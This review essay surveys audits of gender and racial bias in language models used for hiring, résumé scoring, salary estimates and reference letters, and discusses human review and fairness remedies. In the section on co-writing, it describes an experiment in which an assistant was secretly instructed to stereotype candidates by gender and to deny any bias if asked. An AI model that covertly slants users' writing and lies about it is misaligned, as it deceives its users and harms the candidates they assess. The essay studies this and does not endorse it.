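In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious résumés for 20 entry-level jobs on a scale of 0 to 100. Each résumé combined work experience, education and skills drawn at random from real distributions with a name typical of Black or White women or men. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. The average gap between Black and White candidates was only 0.07 points, because the high scores of Black women nearly cancelled the low scores of Black men. An audit of race alone would therefore have missed most of these differences.

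GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores out of 100 in multiples of five, so an average gap of only 0.3 points could mean that about 6 people in 100 lose five points and everyone else loses nothing. An and colleagues considered a hypothetical employer who hires every candidate scoring at least 80, about 35 per cent of them. Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to be hired than similar White men, White women 1.4 points more likely, and Black men 1.4 points less likely.

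The researchers later tested four more models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to their VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), all five models gave women higher scores, and most gave Black men lower scores than White men.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found very different results with an older screening method. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, they used embedding models to rank résumés by cosine similarity to a job description, making more than three million comparisons. White names had the advantage in 85 per cent of cases and female names in only 11 per cent, and Black men did worst. These percentages show how often a group came out ahead, not by how much. In Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, the researchers argue that tests of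 open models can approximate the effects of proprietary ones. Later audits make that doubtful, because even the direction of the gap varies between models.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, compared models released between 2023 and 2026. They paired fictitious candidates who differed only in name, matched them to about 6,000 real American job postings, and asked each model whether to offer each candidate a phone interview, "yes" or "no". They tested 13 models for gender differences, each on 48,048 pairs of a woman and a man. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, answered "yes" for men 1.92 percentage points more often. Ten of the twelve later models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points. The other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini (released in March 2026), showed no significant difference.

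Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between model generations and suggest that changes in post-training caused it. But one model is weak evidence about a generation, and An and colleagues had found that GPT-3.5 favoured women. The two groups may have used different versions of it, and one asked for a score while the other asked for a yes or no. If the form of the question can change which sex a model favours, part of the apparent reversal may come from the difference in testing. GPT-3.5 Turbo also gave the woman and the man the same answer in about 95 per cent of the pairs.

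The preference for women also appears outside English and American résumés. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, converted 60 résumés to the standard Japanese format and had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, score them from 1 to 10 under 12 pairs of names. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average. The preference for women was significant in four models but not in Llama 3.3 70B. Removing the names eliminated nearly all of the difference, so the models were probably reacting to the names themselves. Women had an advantage in applications for both nurse and finance manager, although Heilman's lack-of-fit account would predict a disadvantage in a job that seems masculine.

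Hoffstedde and colleagues also describe Rozado's *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (2026), which audited 22 models across 70 professions and found that nearly all the models favoured women. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. Gaebler and colleagues suspect that post-training meant to correct bias caused this, but their audit could not test that.

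There are exceptions. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), the gaps differed in direction between models, kinds of résumé and combinations of race and gender. Some effect sizes (d) exceeded 2, partly because the models gave almost the same mark every time. If repeated marks have a standard deviation of half a point, a gap of one point out of 100 gives a d of 2, so the gap in points is more informative than d. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) found that newer models reacted less to explicit gender and race, but biases related to educational background remained.

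Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave older models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4 the same 120 résumés under different names or pronouns. The models hired women about 14 per cent more often than men and generally rated them as more qualified, but most offered women less money. Across all industries, the pay gap was under 3 cents in the dollar.

Keita and colleagues also asked five models to estimate salaries. All five gave a higher estimate for the male version of a résumé, by 1.0 to 2.8 per cent, but the two versions also described the candidate in different words. When the descriptions were identical, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert with fairness training. Because the prompt asked for a "predicted" salary, a model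 could have repeated the labour market's pay gap even if it would rate the woman just as highly. This explanation fits the results of Gerszberg and colleagues less well, because they asked the model what salary it would offer.

The evidence from these audits indicates that the tested models slightly favor women in hiring decisions and merit scores, but the results vary enough that an employer would need to test the particular model and question it uses. None of the audits covers the strongest models of late 2026.

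### How communal wording and higher scores can coexist

A model could describe women in more communal words and still rate them as high as men, or higher, because "warm" and "helpful" are compliments. The kind of praise in a letter is separate from how strongly it recommends someone. The 2023 letters suggested that ChatGPT tended to add communal praise for women more than it withheld agentic praise, a pattern that need not lower their scores.

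Writing a letter involves hundreds of word choices, each of which can reflect associations in the pretraining text, while scoring a candidate requires only a number. Post-training may have made the model generous to women when someone openly asks it to judge them, but the model could still describe women and men differently in letters.

The tests also measure different things. A name-swap test of scoring gives the model identical documents, so it leaves out any disadvantage that comes from how the original documents were written. Suppose the evaluator who gave Anton's more agentic letter 10 points and Anna's 8 now adds a point for any woman. If Anna and Anton have identical letters, Anna wins by 1 point, and an auditor would report a preference for women. With their original letters, Anna gets 8 + 1 = 9 points and still loses to Anton's 10, even though the evaluator favours women.

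The result depends on which effect is larger. With letters as similar as those ChatGPT-5 wrote for Hannah and Eric, even a small bonus would put the woman ahead. An audit of the whole process would have one model write the letters from matched notes and a second model score them, then compare the final marks.

### Whether the same words earn the same credit

Kitahara and Yamaguchi studied wording directly, but in job advertisements rather than in praise. They gave their 20 agentic and 20 communal advertisements to six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model played a recruitment agent and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly it would recommend the job to a candidate. The profile gave only the candidate's gender and the fact that they were looking for a new job.

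| Candidate | Agentic advertisements | Communal advertisements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 6.72 | 7.53 | 0.82 |
| Man | 6.85 | 7.11 | 0.26 |

The differences come from unrounded averages. Women's scores were significantly lower for the agentic jobs, while the smaller drop for men could be due to chance. Kitahara and Yamaguchi conclude that agentic language penalises women.

The table could also mean that the models mainly rated women as better suited to caring jobs, since women scored only 0.13 points below men for the agentic jobs but 0.42 points above them for the communal ones. Without neutral advertisements for comparison, the results can't show whether agentic words lowered women's scores or communal words raised them. Kitahara and Yamaguchi also tested women and men separately. To show that wording affected women more, they needed to test the 0.56-point difference between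 the two drops, but they report no such test.

The job titles changed along with the wording, for example from regional director to patient care coordinator. To check whether the titles caused the effect, Kitahara and Yamaguchi repeated the test with only the descriptions. Women's scores were then 0.69 points lower for agentic advertisements, and men's were 0.28 points lower, though the difference for men was again not significant. With only the titles, neither group's scores changed significantly.

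The description therefore seems to matter more than the title, but it can also reveal the job. One agentic description includes the phrase "lead client pursuits", which suggests a sales job even without the title. A cleaner test would use two advertisements for the same job, with the same duties, one in agentic language and one in communal language.

The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and only three of the six individually showed a significant effect for women. They also received only the candidate's gender and the advertisement. Kitahara and Yamaguchi accept that such bare profiles probably exaggerate the effect compared with full résumés. When the models instead rated interest from a job seeker's point of view, the difference for women almost disappeared.

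The same study found larger differences by race. Some advertisements used inclusive language, and others used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit", which can be a polite way to exclude people. Black candidates scored 2.20 points lower with these phrases than with inclusive language, and White candidates scored 1.00 point lower. This removed most of the lead that Black candidates had with inclusive language (8.45 against 7.16) and left the two groups almost level (6.25 against 6.16).

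The experiment by Keita and colleagues comes closer to testing praise, because the words described the candidate. The researchers crossed agentic and communal descriptions with women's and men's names in 300 résumés. Four models then estimated salaries for these résumés, each acting as both an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert. Agentic descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, by 1.0 to 2.9 per cent. The increase differed significantly by the candidate's apparent gender only when Mistral 7B acted as the ordinary recruiter.

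These models therefore seem to have given agentic descriptions about the same weight for women and men, although 300 résumés could easily be too few to detect a small difference. The descriptions also differed in more than register, since the agentic versions could call someone a "board committee chair" or "senior manager", while the communal ones could say "people manager" or "team lead". A recruiter might reasonably expect a board committee chair to earn more than a team lead.

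Another experiment, reported in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025), kept the content closer to constant but did not vary the candidate's gender. Seven models scored interview answers on a five-point scale. Each answer had a confident version and a hedged version with phrases such as "I think" and "it seems". Confident answers averaged 3.28 and hedged ones 2.61, about 20 per cent lower. The models' explanations of their final decisions included complaints about missing detail for 90 per cent of the hedged interviews and 80 per cent of the confident ones, even though both versions contained the same information.

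This is good evidence that wording alone can change a model's score, but weaker evidence of harm to women. Kharchenko and colleagues cite a study in which women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words in job interviews and men used 20.3. The experiment's hedged answers probably contained far more than two extra hedges per 1,000 words, so the average woman would lose much less than 0.67 points.

Nobody seems to have published the most direct experiment, in which a model scores finished references that state the same facts in different registers and under different names. It would extend the earlier check on Anna's two letters to many sets of facts about invented candidates, and add a plain letter to each agentic and communal pair. The plain letter would show whether agentic praise raises the score or communal praise lowers it. Before a model scored the letters, human readers would check that all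 three versions reported the same achievements and recommended the candidate equally strongly. Otherwise, differences in score might reflect a better record or a more enthusiastic referee.

The model would then score every letter under women's and men's names for several kinds of job. For each set of facts, the researchers would calculate:

difference in weight = (agentic − communal, for the man) − (agentic − communal, for the woman)

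If agentic wording adds 1 point to Anton's score and 0.6 to Anna's, the difference in weight is 0.4 points. This difference combines four scores, and each adds random variation. If the scores vary independently, each with a standard deviation of half a point, about 200 sets of facts would give the researchers an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points.

### What a small gap does at a strict cut-off

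A small difference in average scores can matter a lot when an employer takes only the top few candidates. Suppose that both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and that women score 0.15 standard deviations lower than men on average, which is about the disadvantage that communal wording seems to have given them in the psychology letters.

An employer sets a cut-off that 5 per cent of women pass. On a bell curve, that point is 1.645 standard deviations above the women's average. The men's average is 0.15 higher, so the same cut-off is only 1.495 standard deviations above it, and about 6.7 per cent of men pass. The ratio of the two rates is:

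5 ÷ 6.7 ≈ 0.74

This ratio is below the threshold in the four-fifths rule, the US guideline that treats a selection rate under 80 per cent of the highest group's rate as a sign of adverse impact. The same gap in scores gives a different ratio when the cut-off score for selection changes.

| Women who pass | Men who pass | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56.0% | 0.89 |
| 35% | 40.7% | 0.86 |
| 20% | 24.5% | 0.82 |
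| 10% | 12.9% | 0.78 |
| 5% | 6.7% | 0.74 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 0.68 |

A model could therefore meet the guideline at an employer that interviews a third of its applicants and fail it at one that interviews a twentieth, so an auditor needs to know where the employer will set the cut-off. At the cut-off of 80 that An and colleagues used, GPT-3.5 would comfortably meet the guideline. If the four groups were equal in size, about 33 per cent of Black men and 36 per cent of Black women would pass, a ratio of about 0.91.

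Small numbers make the ratio unreliable. Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply, and each person has a 5 per cent chance of passing. On average 10 people in each group pass, but the numbers might be 8 and 12, a ratio of 0.67. By chance alone, one group's rate would fall below four-fifths of the other's more than half the time. An auditor should also check whether chance could explain the gap.

In the illustration, the model's score alone determines the decision. If the employer also considers interviews and test results, and these do not differ by gender, the gap in the final ranking will usually be smaller.

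### The rules that apply

Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite 2023 guidance in which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission applied the four-fifths rule to hiring software and AI. A low ratio is a reason to ask the employer to show that the selection method is related to the job, but it does not prove unlawful discrimination.

Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a company that sells hiring software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling does not establish that the software discriminated. The case matters beyond Workday because the defendant is the software supplier, not the employer who rejected the applicants.

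New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires bias audits of automated tools for employment decisions. It defines these as tools that produce a simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation, and substantially assist or replace human discretion in hiring or promotion. A model that gives Anna's application 7 out of 10 could easily meet this definition if the employer relies on the score. A more broadly framed Illinois law, passed in 2024 and effective January 2026, makes employers liable for using AI in hiring or promotion in a way that has a discriminatory effect.

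The European Union's AI Act classifies systems for recruitment or selection as high-risk. Their providers will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most of these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026).

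It is much less clear whether any of these rules cover a tool that only drafts a reference. Local Law 144 probably does not apply, because a page of prose is hardly a simplified output and the professor who signs it does not make the hiring decision. The AI Act's category depends on a system's intended use, so it probably would not cover a general chatbot that a professor uses to write a letter. It would cover a product sold for evaluating job candidates, even if the product presented its evaluation as a letter.

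Tools for writing performance reviews are harder to classify. The AI Act also lists systems intended for evaluating workers' performance, so a tool that suggests a rating along with the text is likely to count as high-risk. The case for exemption is stronger for a tool that only turns a manager's notes into paragraphs. Under the Illinois law, an employer might still be liable if the wording led it to promote fewer women, but someone would have to show that the wording caused the difference.

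## When a person writes or decides with a model's help

A professor who asks a model for a recommendation letter can edit it before signing, and a recruiter can overrule a model's score. Audits of letters and scores have mostly examined what models produce on their own, but what reaches an employer also depends on how much of that output people keep. In experiments, people have often kept much of the model's output, sometimes without noticing anything odd about it.

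### From the draft to the finished text

*Contaminated Collaboration*, the study that compared unaided students with Llama 3.3 70B, provides the most direct test. In the full experiment, 123 undergraduates each wrote a career plan for one invented graduate, who had either a man's or a woman's name. Every biography contained two agentic and two communal experiences. One group worked without AI, while the other two could send Llama between 3 and 15 messages. For one of these groups, Llama had hidden "neutral" instructions to avoid bias and stereotypical jobs. For the other, it had hidden instructions to treat men as naturally driven and women as naturally warm, and to deny being biased if asked.

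| Students' help | Agency score, essays about men | Agency score, essays about women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.750 | 0.632 | 0.117 |
| Neutral assistant | 0.676 | 0.644 | 0.032 |
| Stereotyping assistant | 0.723 | 0.481 | 0.242 |

The large gap in the last row comes from less agentic essays about women. Essays written with the stereotyping assistant scored 0.151 lower than unaided essays when the graduate was a woman, but only 0.027 lower when the graduate was a man. Llama showed the same pattern when it wrote alone under that instruction, scoring 0.631 for men and 0.288 for women. With the assistant, the students' essays about women moved a little less than halfway from the unaided essays to the model's own. Since students could ask for a whole draft and then edit it, some of this shift may come from copied text rather than a change in how they saw the graduate.

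The neutral assistant narrowed the gap mostly by making essays about men less agentic, though chance could explain the narrowing. The comparison between the stereotyping assistant and no AI is also less certain than the researchers suggest, because the gap grew by 0.125 with a margin of error of about 0.14. But the fall in women's scores was significant by itself, and the difference between the two assistants is far too large to be due to chance.

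The assistant also affected which careers the students recommended. With the stereotyping version, students chose a job in which more than 60 per cent of American workers were of the graduate's gender in 71 per cent of essays. The figure was 45 per cent without AI and 39 per cent with the neutral assistant. The lower figure is not clear evidence of neutrality, because the neutral group recommended male-dominated jobs to about 60 per cent of both the men and the women. Such a job counts as a match with the stereotype for a man but not for a woman, so recommending them equally often to both lowers the figure.

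None of the 42 students with the stereotyping assistant reported anything unusual about its suggestions, and they rated its influence on their writing slightly lower than the neutral group did (3.9 out of 5 against 4.1). But each student wrote about only one graduate, and a warm career plan for a woman doesn't look suspicious until someone compares it with the plan for an otherwise identical man. A referee who writes only about Anna can't make that comparison either.

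The study shows that bias can transfer, but it doesn't establish that ordinary assistants transfer it. Most people use an assistant with neither of the study's instructions, and no group in the experiment had one. The researchers created the bias through those instructions, and the gap in the essays Llama wrote alone had an effect size of 1.9, about seven times the 0.27 in ChatGPT's letters from 2023. With about 20 essays in each cell of the table, the experiment could not have detected the transfer of a bias as small as ChatGPT's. Also, 72 per cent of the participants were men. The gap was similar when the researchers analysed the men alone, but there were too few women to tell whether they would respond the same way.

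An earlier experiment found no transfer of gender bias from a model's suggestions to people's writing, probably because the suggestions themselves showed no measurable bias. Wambsganss, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models*, studied 231 students who wrote peer reviews in German, 139 of them with sentences suggested by GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Reviews written with and without these suggestions did not differ significantly in how closely they linked other words to male and female terms. The reviews were also about a business plan, which gives a writer little reason to describe anyone as warm or driven. Inside GPT-2, male names were much closer than female names to words about careers, but this association did not appear in its suggestions, which shows that a stereotype inside a model does not always reach the user.

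When suggestions run against a stereotype, people resist them. Baumler and Daumé (2024), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, had 414 people write short stories on their phones, most of them with a keyboard that offered up to three possible next words. Without suggestions, people wrote about 15 male presidents for every female one. When the keyboard always suggested a woman, they still wrote 2.4 male presidents for every female one. For doctors, the ratio fell from 6.3 to 1.2. Suggestions that agreed with the stereotype made no significant difference, presumably because most writers already followed it.

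These stories are about who holds a job rather than how a referee praises someone, but they suggest that a balanced draft does not guarantee a balanced letter. Baumler and Daumé also measured agency in three stories whose opening words gave the character's gender. In two of them, male characters were significantly more agentic than female ones when people had suggestions. But the gaps were no larger with suggestions than without, which makes it doubtful that the model's bias leaked into the stories, as the researchers say it may have. In a story about a town hall meeting, the effect size was about 0.42 with and without suggestions. In one about a teacher, it was 0.38 with them and 0.57 without. The gaps reached significance with suggestions because 340 people had them and 74 did not.

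The three experiments also differ in how much text the model supplied: a word, a sentence, or as much as the student asked for. Transfer was clearest where the model could write whole passages, as it would for a reference. But only that model was instructed to stereotype praise, so it is unclear how much the amount of text mattered.

### How the referee phrases the request

A draft can also change with how a person asks for it. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) had GPT-4 write two versions of each of 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. One version contained features that linguists have found more often in women's language, such as hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), "we" instead of "I", and adjectives like "lovely". The other was more direct. Human raters checked 60 of the rewritten requests and judged that 57 still asked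 for the same thing as the original.

Four older models, including GPT-4 and Gemma 2, generally answered the first kind of request with plainer and less formal text, although Mistral 7B partly reversed the pattern. The complexity of a request explained at most about a third of the variation in the complexity of the answers, and usually much less, so the models were not simply copying the user's style. Signing the request with a woman's or a man's name did not change the answers in this way.

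A professor who writes "Maybe we could put together a lovely letter for Anna?" might therefore get a simpler letter than one who writes "Write a reference for Anna." A test that changes only Anna's name would not detect this effect. The effect could still make letters for women differ from letters for men, because women write a larger share of the letters for women than of the letters for men. With the mix of referees in Cornell's social science letters, about a fifth of any difference between female and male referees' drafts would appear as a difference between letters for women and letters for men.

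The effect is probably smaller in practice than in the experiment, because the rewritten requests contained many features that are uncommon in real ones. Hedges appeared in about 5 per cent of the sentences that Van Koevering and Field checked in one large collection, and tag questions in fewer than 1 per cent. Plainer writing is also not necessarily worse. The study found no difference in politeness or in "clout", the measure of confident, high-status language, but it did not count agentic and communal words or test references.

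### Whether human review catches the bias

Many employers rely on a person to check what a model recommends. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, cite a 2024 survey in which only 21 per cent of companies rejected applicants without human review. To test how well such a check works, they asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 occupations. Each person saw five candidates for a job and had four minutes to choose three. Four candidates were equally qualified, two of them White men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and the fifth was unqualified. Choosing three qualified candidates therefore meant choosing two from one group. The researchers simulated the AI's advice to control its bias.

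| Advice for high-status jobs | Advice favoured White candidates | People favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately for White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Entirely for White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately for the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Entirely for the other group | 0% | 9% |

Without advice, people treated the groups almost equally for these jobs. With moderately biased advice, their choices matched it almost exactly, whichever group it favoured. When the advice was completely one-sided, they resisted a little but still followed it about 90 per cent of the time. Even people who later called the advice poor had often shifted towards it.

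The experiment probably exaggerates how far a careful recruiter would defer to a model. The qualified candidates were equally good by design, so participants lost nothing by using the advice to break a tie, which was reasonable. The advice was never to choose the unqualified candidate, so nobody had to decide whether to follow a recommendation of someone clearly weaker. The participants were also online workers with no stake in the outcome. All the candidates were men, so the study varied race but not gender.

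Close calls between good candidates are common in hiring, however, and a small bias matters most in them. A person who would choose fairly alone can reproduce a model's bias in these cases, so an employer cannot assume that human review removes it. Laws requiring human oversight ensure that somebody can intervene, but that person also needs a way to detect the bias. A recruiter who sees only Anna's score does not know what Anton would have received. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, a commentary on the experiment, argues that current rules calling for humans in the loop fall short because people do not adequately spot the bias that enters their decisions. Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers, said in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), "I don't want to place all the responsibility on people using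 AI."

### When one model writes and another scores

If a referee drafts a letter with a model and the employer screens it with one, its score may depend on which model wrote it. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés written by people before chatbots were common and had several models rewrite only the opening summary. Each model then chose between its own summary and another summary of the same person.

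Most of the models strongly preferred their own summaries to the human ones. After adjusting for signs of quality such as length and style, Xu and colleagues put the preference at 67 to 82 per cent, a difference between two percentages which means that a model picked its own summary about 84 to 91 times in 100. Models were less consistent in preferring their own summaries to other models'. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own over those of Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o, but neither of those two consistently favoured its own. In simulated hiring, candidates who used the employer's model were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people with human-written summaries.

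In these comparisons the models saw only the two summaries, and a preference for style has most influence when there is little else to judge. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, tested whether showing the evaluator the CV as well changes the scores. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 500 candidates, and nine of them also scored the candidates from 1 to 10. When the evaluators saw only the letter, candidates scored 0.45 points higher with a letter from the most favoured writer, Gemini 3.5 Flash, than with the average letter. When the evaluators also saw the CV, the largest such advantage was 0.12 points. The strongest preference for a model's own letters was 0.22 points with the CV, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed none.

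These advantages can still change who gets an interview. Pagan and colleagues gave weaker candidates letters written by a favoured model and stronger candidates letters written by a less favoured one. In the worst pairing, about two of every 25 strong candidates ranked behind weaker ones because of the choice of model. The lowest-scoring letters came from two small models that run free on a laptop, so an applicant without a subscription may be at a disadvantage.

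All of this evidence concerns documents that candidates submit about themselves. If the findings also apply to references, Anna's chances would depend partly on her referee's choice of software, which she does not control. A referee who writes without a model could hurt her chances even if the reference is just as favourable.

### When every candidate gets the same praise

Models might also make references so alike that readers can't use them to tell people apart. The letters in the study by Pagan and colleagues were very positive whichever model wrote them, with an average score of about 0.996 out of 1. That figure overstates how uniform they were, because the scoring program gives almost any long, approving text a score near 1. The letters also varied with the job and the candidate.

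Job applications provide some evidence of harm. Pagan and colleagues cite a study by Galdin and Silbert of Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. Writing a good application used to take effort, so high-ability workers could show their ability by writing one. Once AI writing became widespread, employers could learn much less about an applicant from a well-written application, and high-ability workers were hired 19 per cent less often.

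A reference can lose information in a similar way. Suppose half of all candidates are strong, and referees call 80 per cent of the strong ones and 20 per cent of the weaker ones "outstanding". A committee that reads the word can be 80 per cent sure that the candidate is strong. Now suppose a model adds "outstanding" to 90 per cent of the letters that lack it. The word then appears in 98 per cent of letters for strong candidates and 92 per cent of letters for weaker ones, so a committee that reads it can be only 52 per cent sure. A letter without the word is as bad a sign as before, but only 5 letters in 100 now lack it, instead of 50.

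When a model helps write a recommendation letter, the facts remain more informative than the adjectives. "Top five of eighty students" means the same in a model's letter as in a professor's, as long as the model didn't invent it. A committee that learns to ignore the adjectives would also ignore any difference in register between Anna's letter and Anton's.

It would still have to choose between them, and might rely on the referee's fame, the university's name or its own expectations. Like the readers in Eagly and Steffen's experiment, it may also rely more on gender when it knows less about a person. So identical praise for everyone could remove the difference in wording but increase the difference in weight. None of these experiments tested that.

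### One habit at many employers

Referees and recruiters have different habits, so a candidate who loses marks with one may gain them with another. Employers that use the same model share its habits. Suppose each of five employers has a 30 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting Anna. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject her is about 1 in 400. If they all use the same model and it scores her the same way each time, the chance is 30 per cent. The average number of wrongful rejections is 1.5 in both cases, but in the second case the same people receive all of them.

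Buying from different suppliers would help only if their models made different errors. When the nine evaluators in the study by Pagan and colleagues had only cover letters, their rankings of the eleven writers for the same candidate had an average correlation of 0.63. When they also had the CV, it fell to 0.27. The models therefore shared some preferences in writing, but these affected their rankings much less once the CV was included. Human recruiters can share a stereotype too, so their errors are not fully independent either.

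Repeated use of the same model also strengthens Madera and colleagues' argument that small disadvantages add up over a career. Differences between human referees can partly cancel out, but a model's tendency would cancel out less if the same model drafted or scored a person's assessments at every job. Which group would lose depends on the model's tendency. The 2023 letters mostly gave men the more agentic praise, while most recent models give women slightly higher scores. If employers repeatedly used one of those models for screening, the applicants who lost interviews because of it would more often be men.

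## What fair wording would be and which remedies work

"Fair" can mean at least three things when applied to letters. Equal treatment means that the same facts get the same words, whatever the person's name. Equal averages means that women and men, as groups, get equal shares of agentic and communal wording. Accuracy means that a letter contains what is true and important about its subject and nothing false.

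A name-swap test checks equal treatment. Wan and Chang compare group averages instead, but their prompts contain the same few facts for every group. In their benchmark, equal treatment would therefore produce equal averages. With real people, equal treatment and equal averages can conflict.

### Three hard cases

Suppose Anna is a nurse, and several families have written to thank her for her kindness. An accurate recommendation letter would mention this, because kindness is part of nursing well. Equal treatment only requires the same sentence for a male nurse with the same record. But if most of the hospital's nurses are women and most of its surgeons are men, its letters for women will contain more communal praise on average. Equalising the averages would mean cutting praise for kindness from the nurses' letters or adding it to the surgeons'. It makes more sense to compare letters for women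 and men in the same job.

That does not help when women and men in the same job have done different things. Suppose 60 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men mentored students. A writer who ignores names puts four communal sentences in the letter of anyone who mentored and two in everyone else's:

women's average = 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2

men's average = 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.6

These letters can be accurate and treat everyone alike even though the averages differ by 0.6 sentences. The writer could close the gap by writing three communal sentences instead of four for each woman who mentored, but she would then get less space for her mentoring than a man who did the same amount. If the women mentored more because their department kept asking them to, the department should share the work more fairly, because leaving the mentoring out of their letters would hide the unequal workload without fixing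 it.

Suppose a referee gives a model only Anna's name and degree. The model could write that she led a research team, and write the same about Anton. The two letters would meet the standards of equal treatment and equal averages, even if neither had led anything. An accurate letter would be about two sentences long, and a committee might read it as faint praise. To get a longer letter that is still accurate, the referee would have to supply more facts.

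Accuracy alone is not enough either. Both invented letters about Anna at the start could be true, since she may have both taken charge of her classmates and listened to them. A writer who always praised men for taking charge and women for listening could be biased without writing anything false.

The most defensible target is therefore accuracy combined with equal treatment. The writer uses only what the notes support and selects from them the same way under either name. If the averages still differ, that is a reason to check whether the facts differ. The notes need checking too, because a model that treats names equally will still repeat any slant in them.

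### Whether the fault lies in the words

A fourth position is that calling a woman caring is fine, and that the fault lies with readers who undervalue care. Leung, Sagar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI Mitigate Bias in Writing Letters of Recommendation?*, an editorial about doctors, stress that the aim is not to call women "caring" or "nurturing" less often, since ideally every doctor would be both. If a committee marks someone down for helping colleagues, leaving that help out of the letter doesn't change the committee's priorities, and it makes the work harder to reward.

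The best reply is that Anna needs a job this year and her referee cannot change what the committee values. She could lose the post if the letter is written for a committee that values communal work more than this one does. Even if committees did value it more, women might not benefit as much as men. At the firm Wynn and Carian studied, communal behaviour was associated with higher ratings for men but not for women.

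The position is stronger as advice to employers than to referees. An employer can decide that mentoring counts towards promotion and check that it counts equally for everyone. A referee can show the value of communal work by describing what the person did and what resulted. For example, "she taught three new students to run the equipment, and all three finished their projects" is more useful to a committee than "she is helpful".

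### Telling a model to be fair

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt asking the model to avoid bias. Wan and Chang tested this instruction on 96 randomly chosen prompts for each kind of text. They measured bias as the variance of the ratio gaps between groups, so zero would mean every group had the same average.

In GPT-3.5's letters, the instruction reduced the gender measure from 40.99 to 3.15 but raised the race measure from 13.57 to 51.36. Measured in points of the ratio, the gap between women and men shrank from about 9 to 2.5, while the standard deviation across the four racial groups grew from 3.7 to 7.2. A user who checked only for gender would have thought the instruction worked.

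The table shows the overall measure, which averages the results for gender, race and the two combined. The last column gives the results for a rewriting method that Wan and Chang propose as an alternative.

| Model | Texts | No remedy | Fairness instruction | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Letters | 32.7 | 39.1 | 19.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Letters | 33.7 | 86.4 | 22.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Letters | 44.4 | 33.6 | 13.7 |
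| GPT-3.5 | All three kinds | 47.3 | 35.5 | 24.1 |
| Mistral 7B | All three kinds | 36.0 | 64.8 | 37.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | All three kinds | 45.9 | 43.0 | 41.9 |

Across all three kinds of text, the instruction reduced bias in GPT-3.5, greatly increased it in Mistral and barely changed it in Llama 3. Of the 27 combinations of model, kind of text and type of bias, 14 got worse and 13 got better. The instruction's effect was therefore unpredictable rather than generally harmful, though Wan and Chang emphasise that such instructions often increase bias.

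Some of that unpredictability probably comes from the small sample. With no remedy, the gender measure for Mistral's reviews of professors was 36.61 on the full benchmark but 0.05 on the 96 prompts. If the choice of prompts can change the result that much, some of the changes after the instruction may also be due to chance.

Studies of other tasks have found similarly mixed results. Hoffstedde and colleagues told five models to disregard the candidate's name and gender when scoring Japanese résumés. Women's lead fell only from 0.16 to 0.14 points out of ten, which could be chance. Gerszberg and colleagues tried two prompt changes in their hiring study, and neither worked. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), anti-bias instructions brought hiring bias close to zero in simple tests, but in more realistic ones interview rates could differ by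 up to 15 per cent, depending on the model, the context and the exact instruction.

The most favourable evidence comes from newer models. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic guidance for people in India, added the sentence "Please ensure your response is fair and unbiased" to its prompts. This usually reduced the differences between groups, but for some models it increased them. In *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), a study of mortgage decisions, none of the anti-bias prompts reduced disparities in all four models. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to act as a fair-lending examiner widened its gap in denial rates from 12.0 to 14.1 percentage points.

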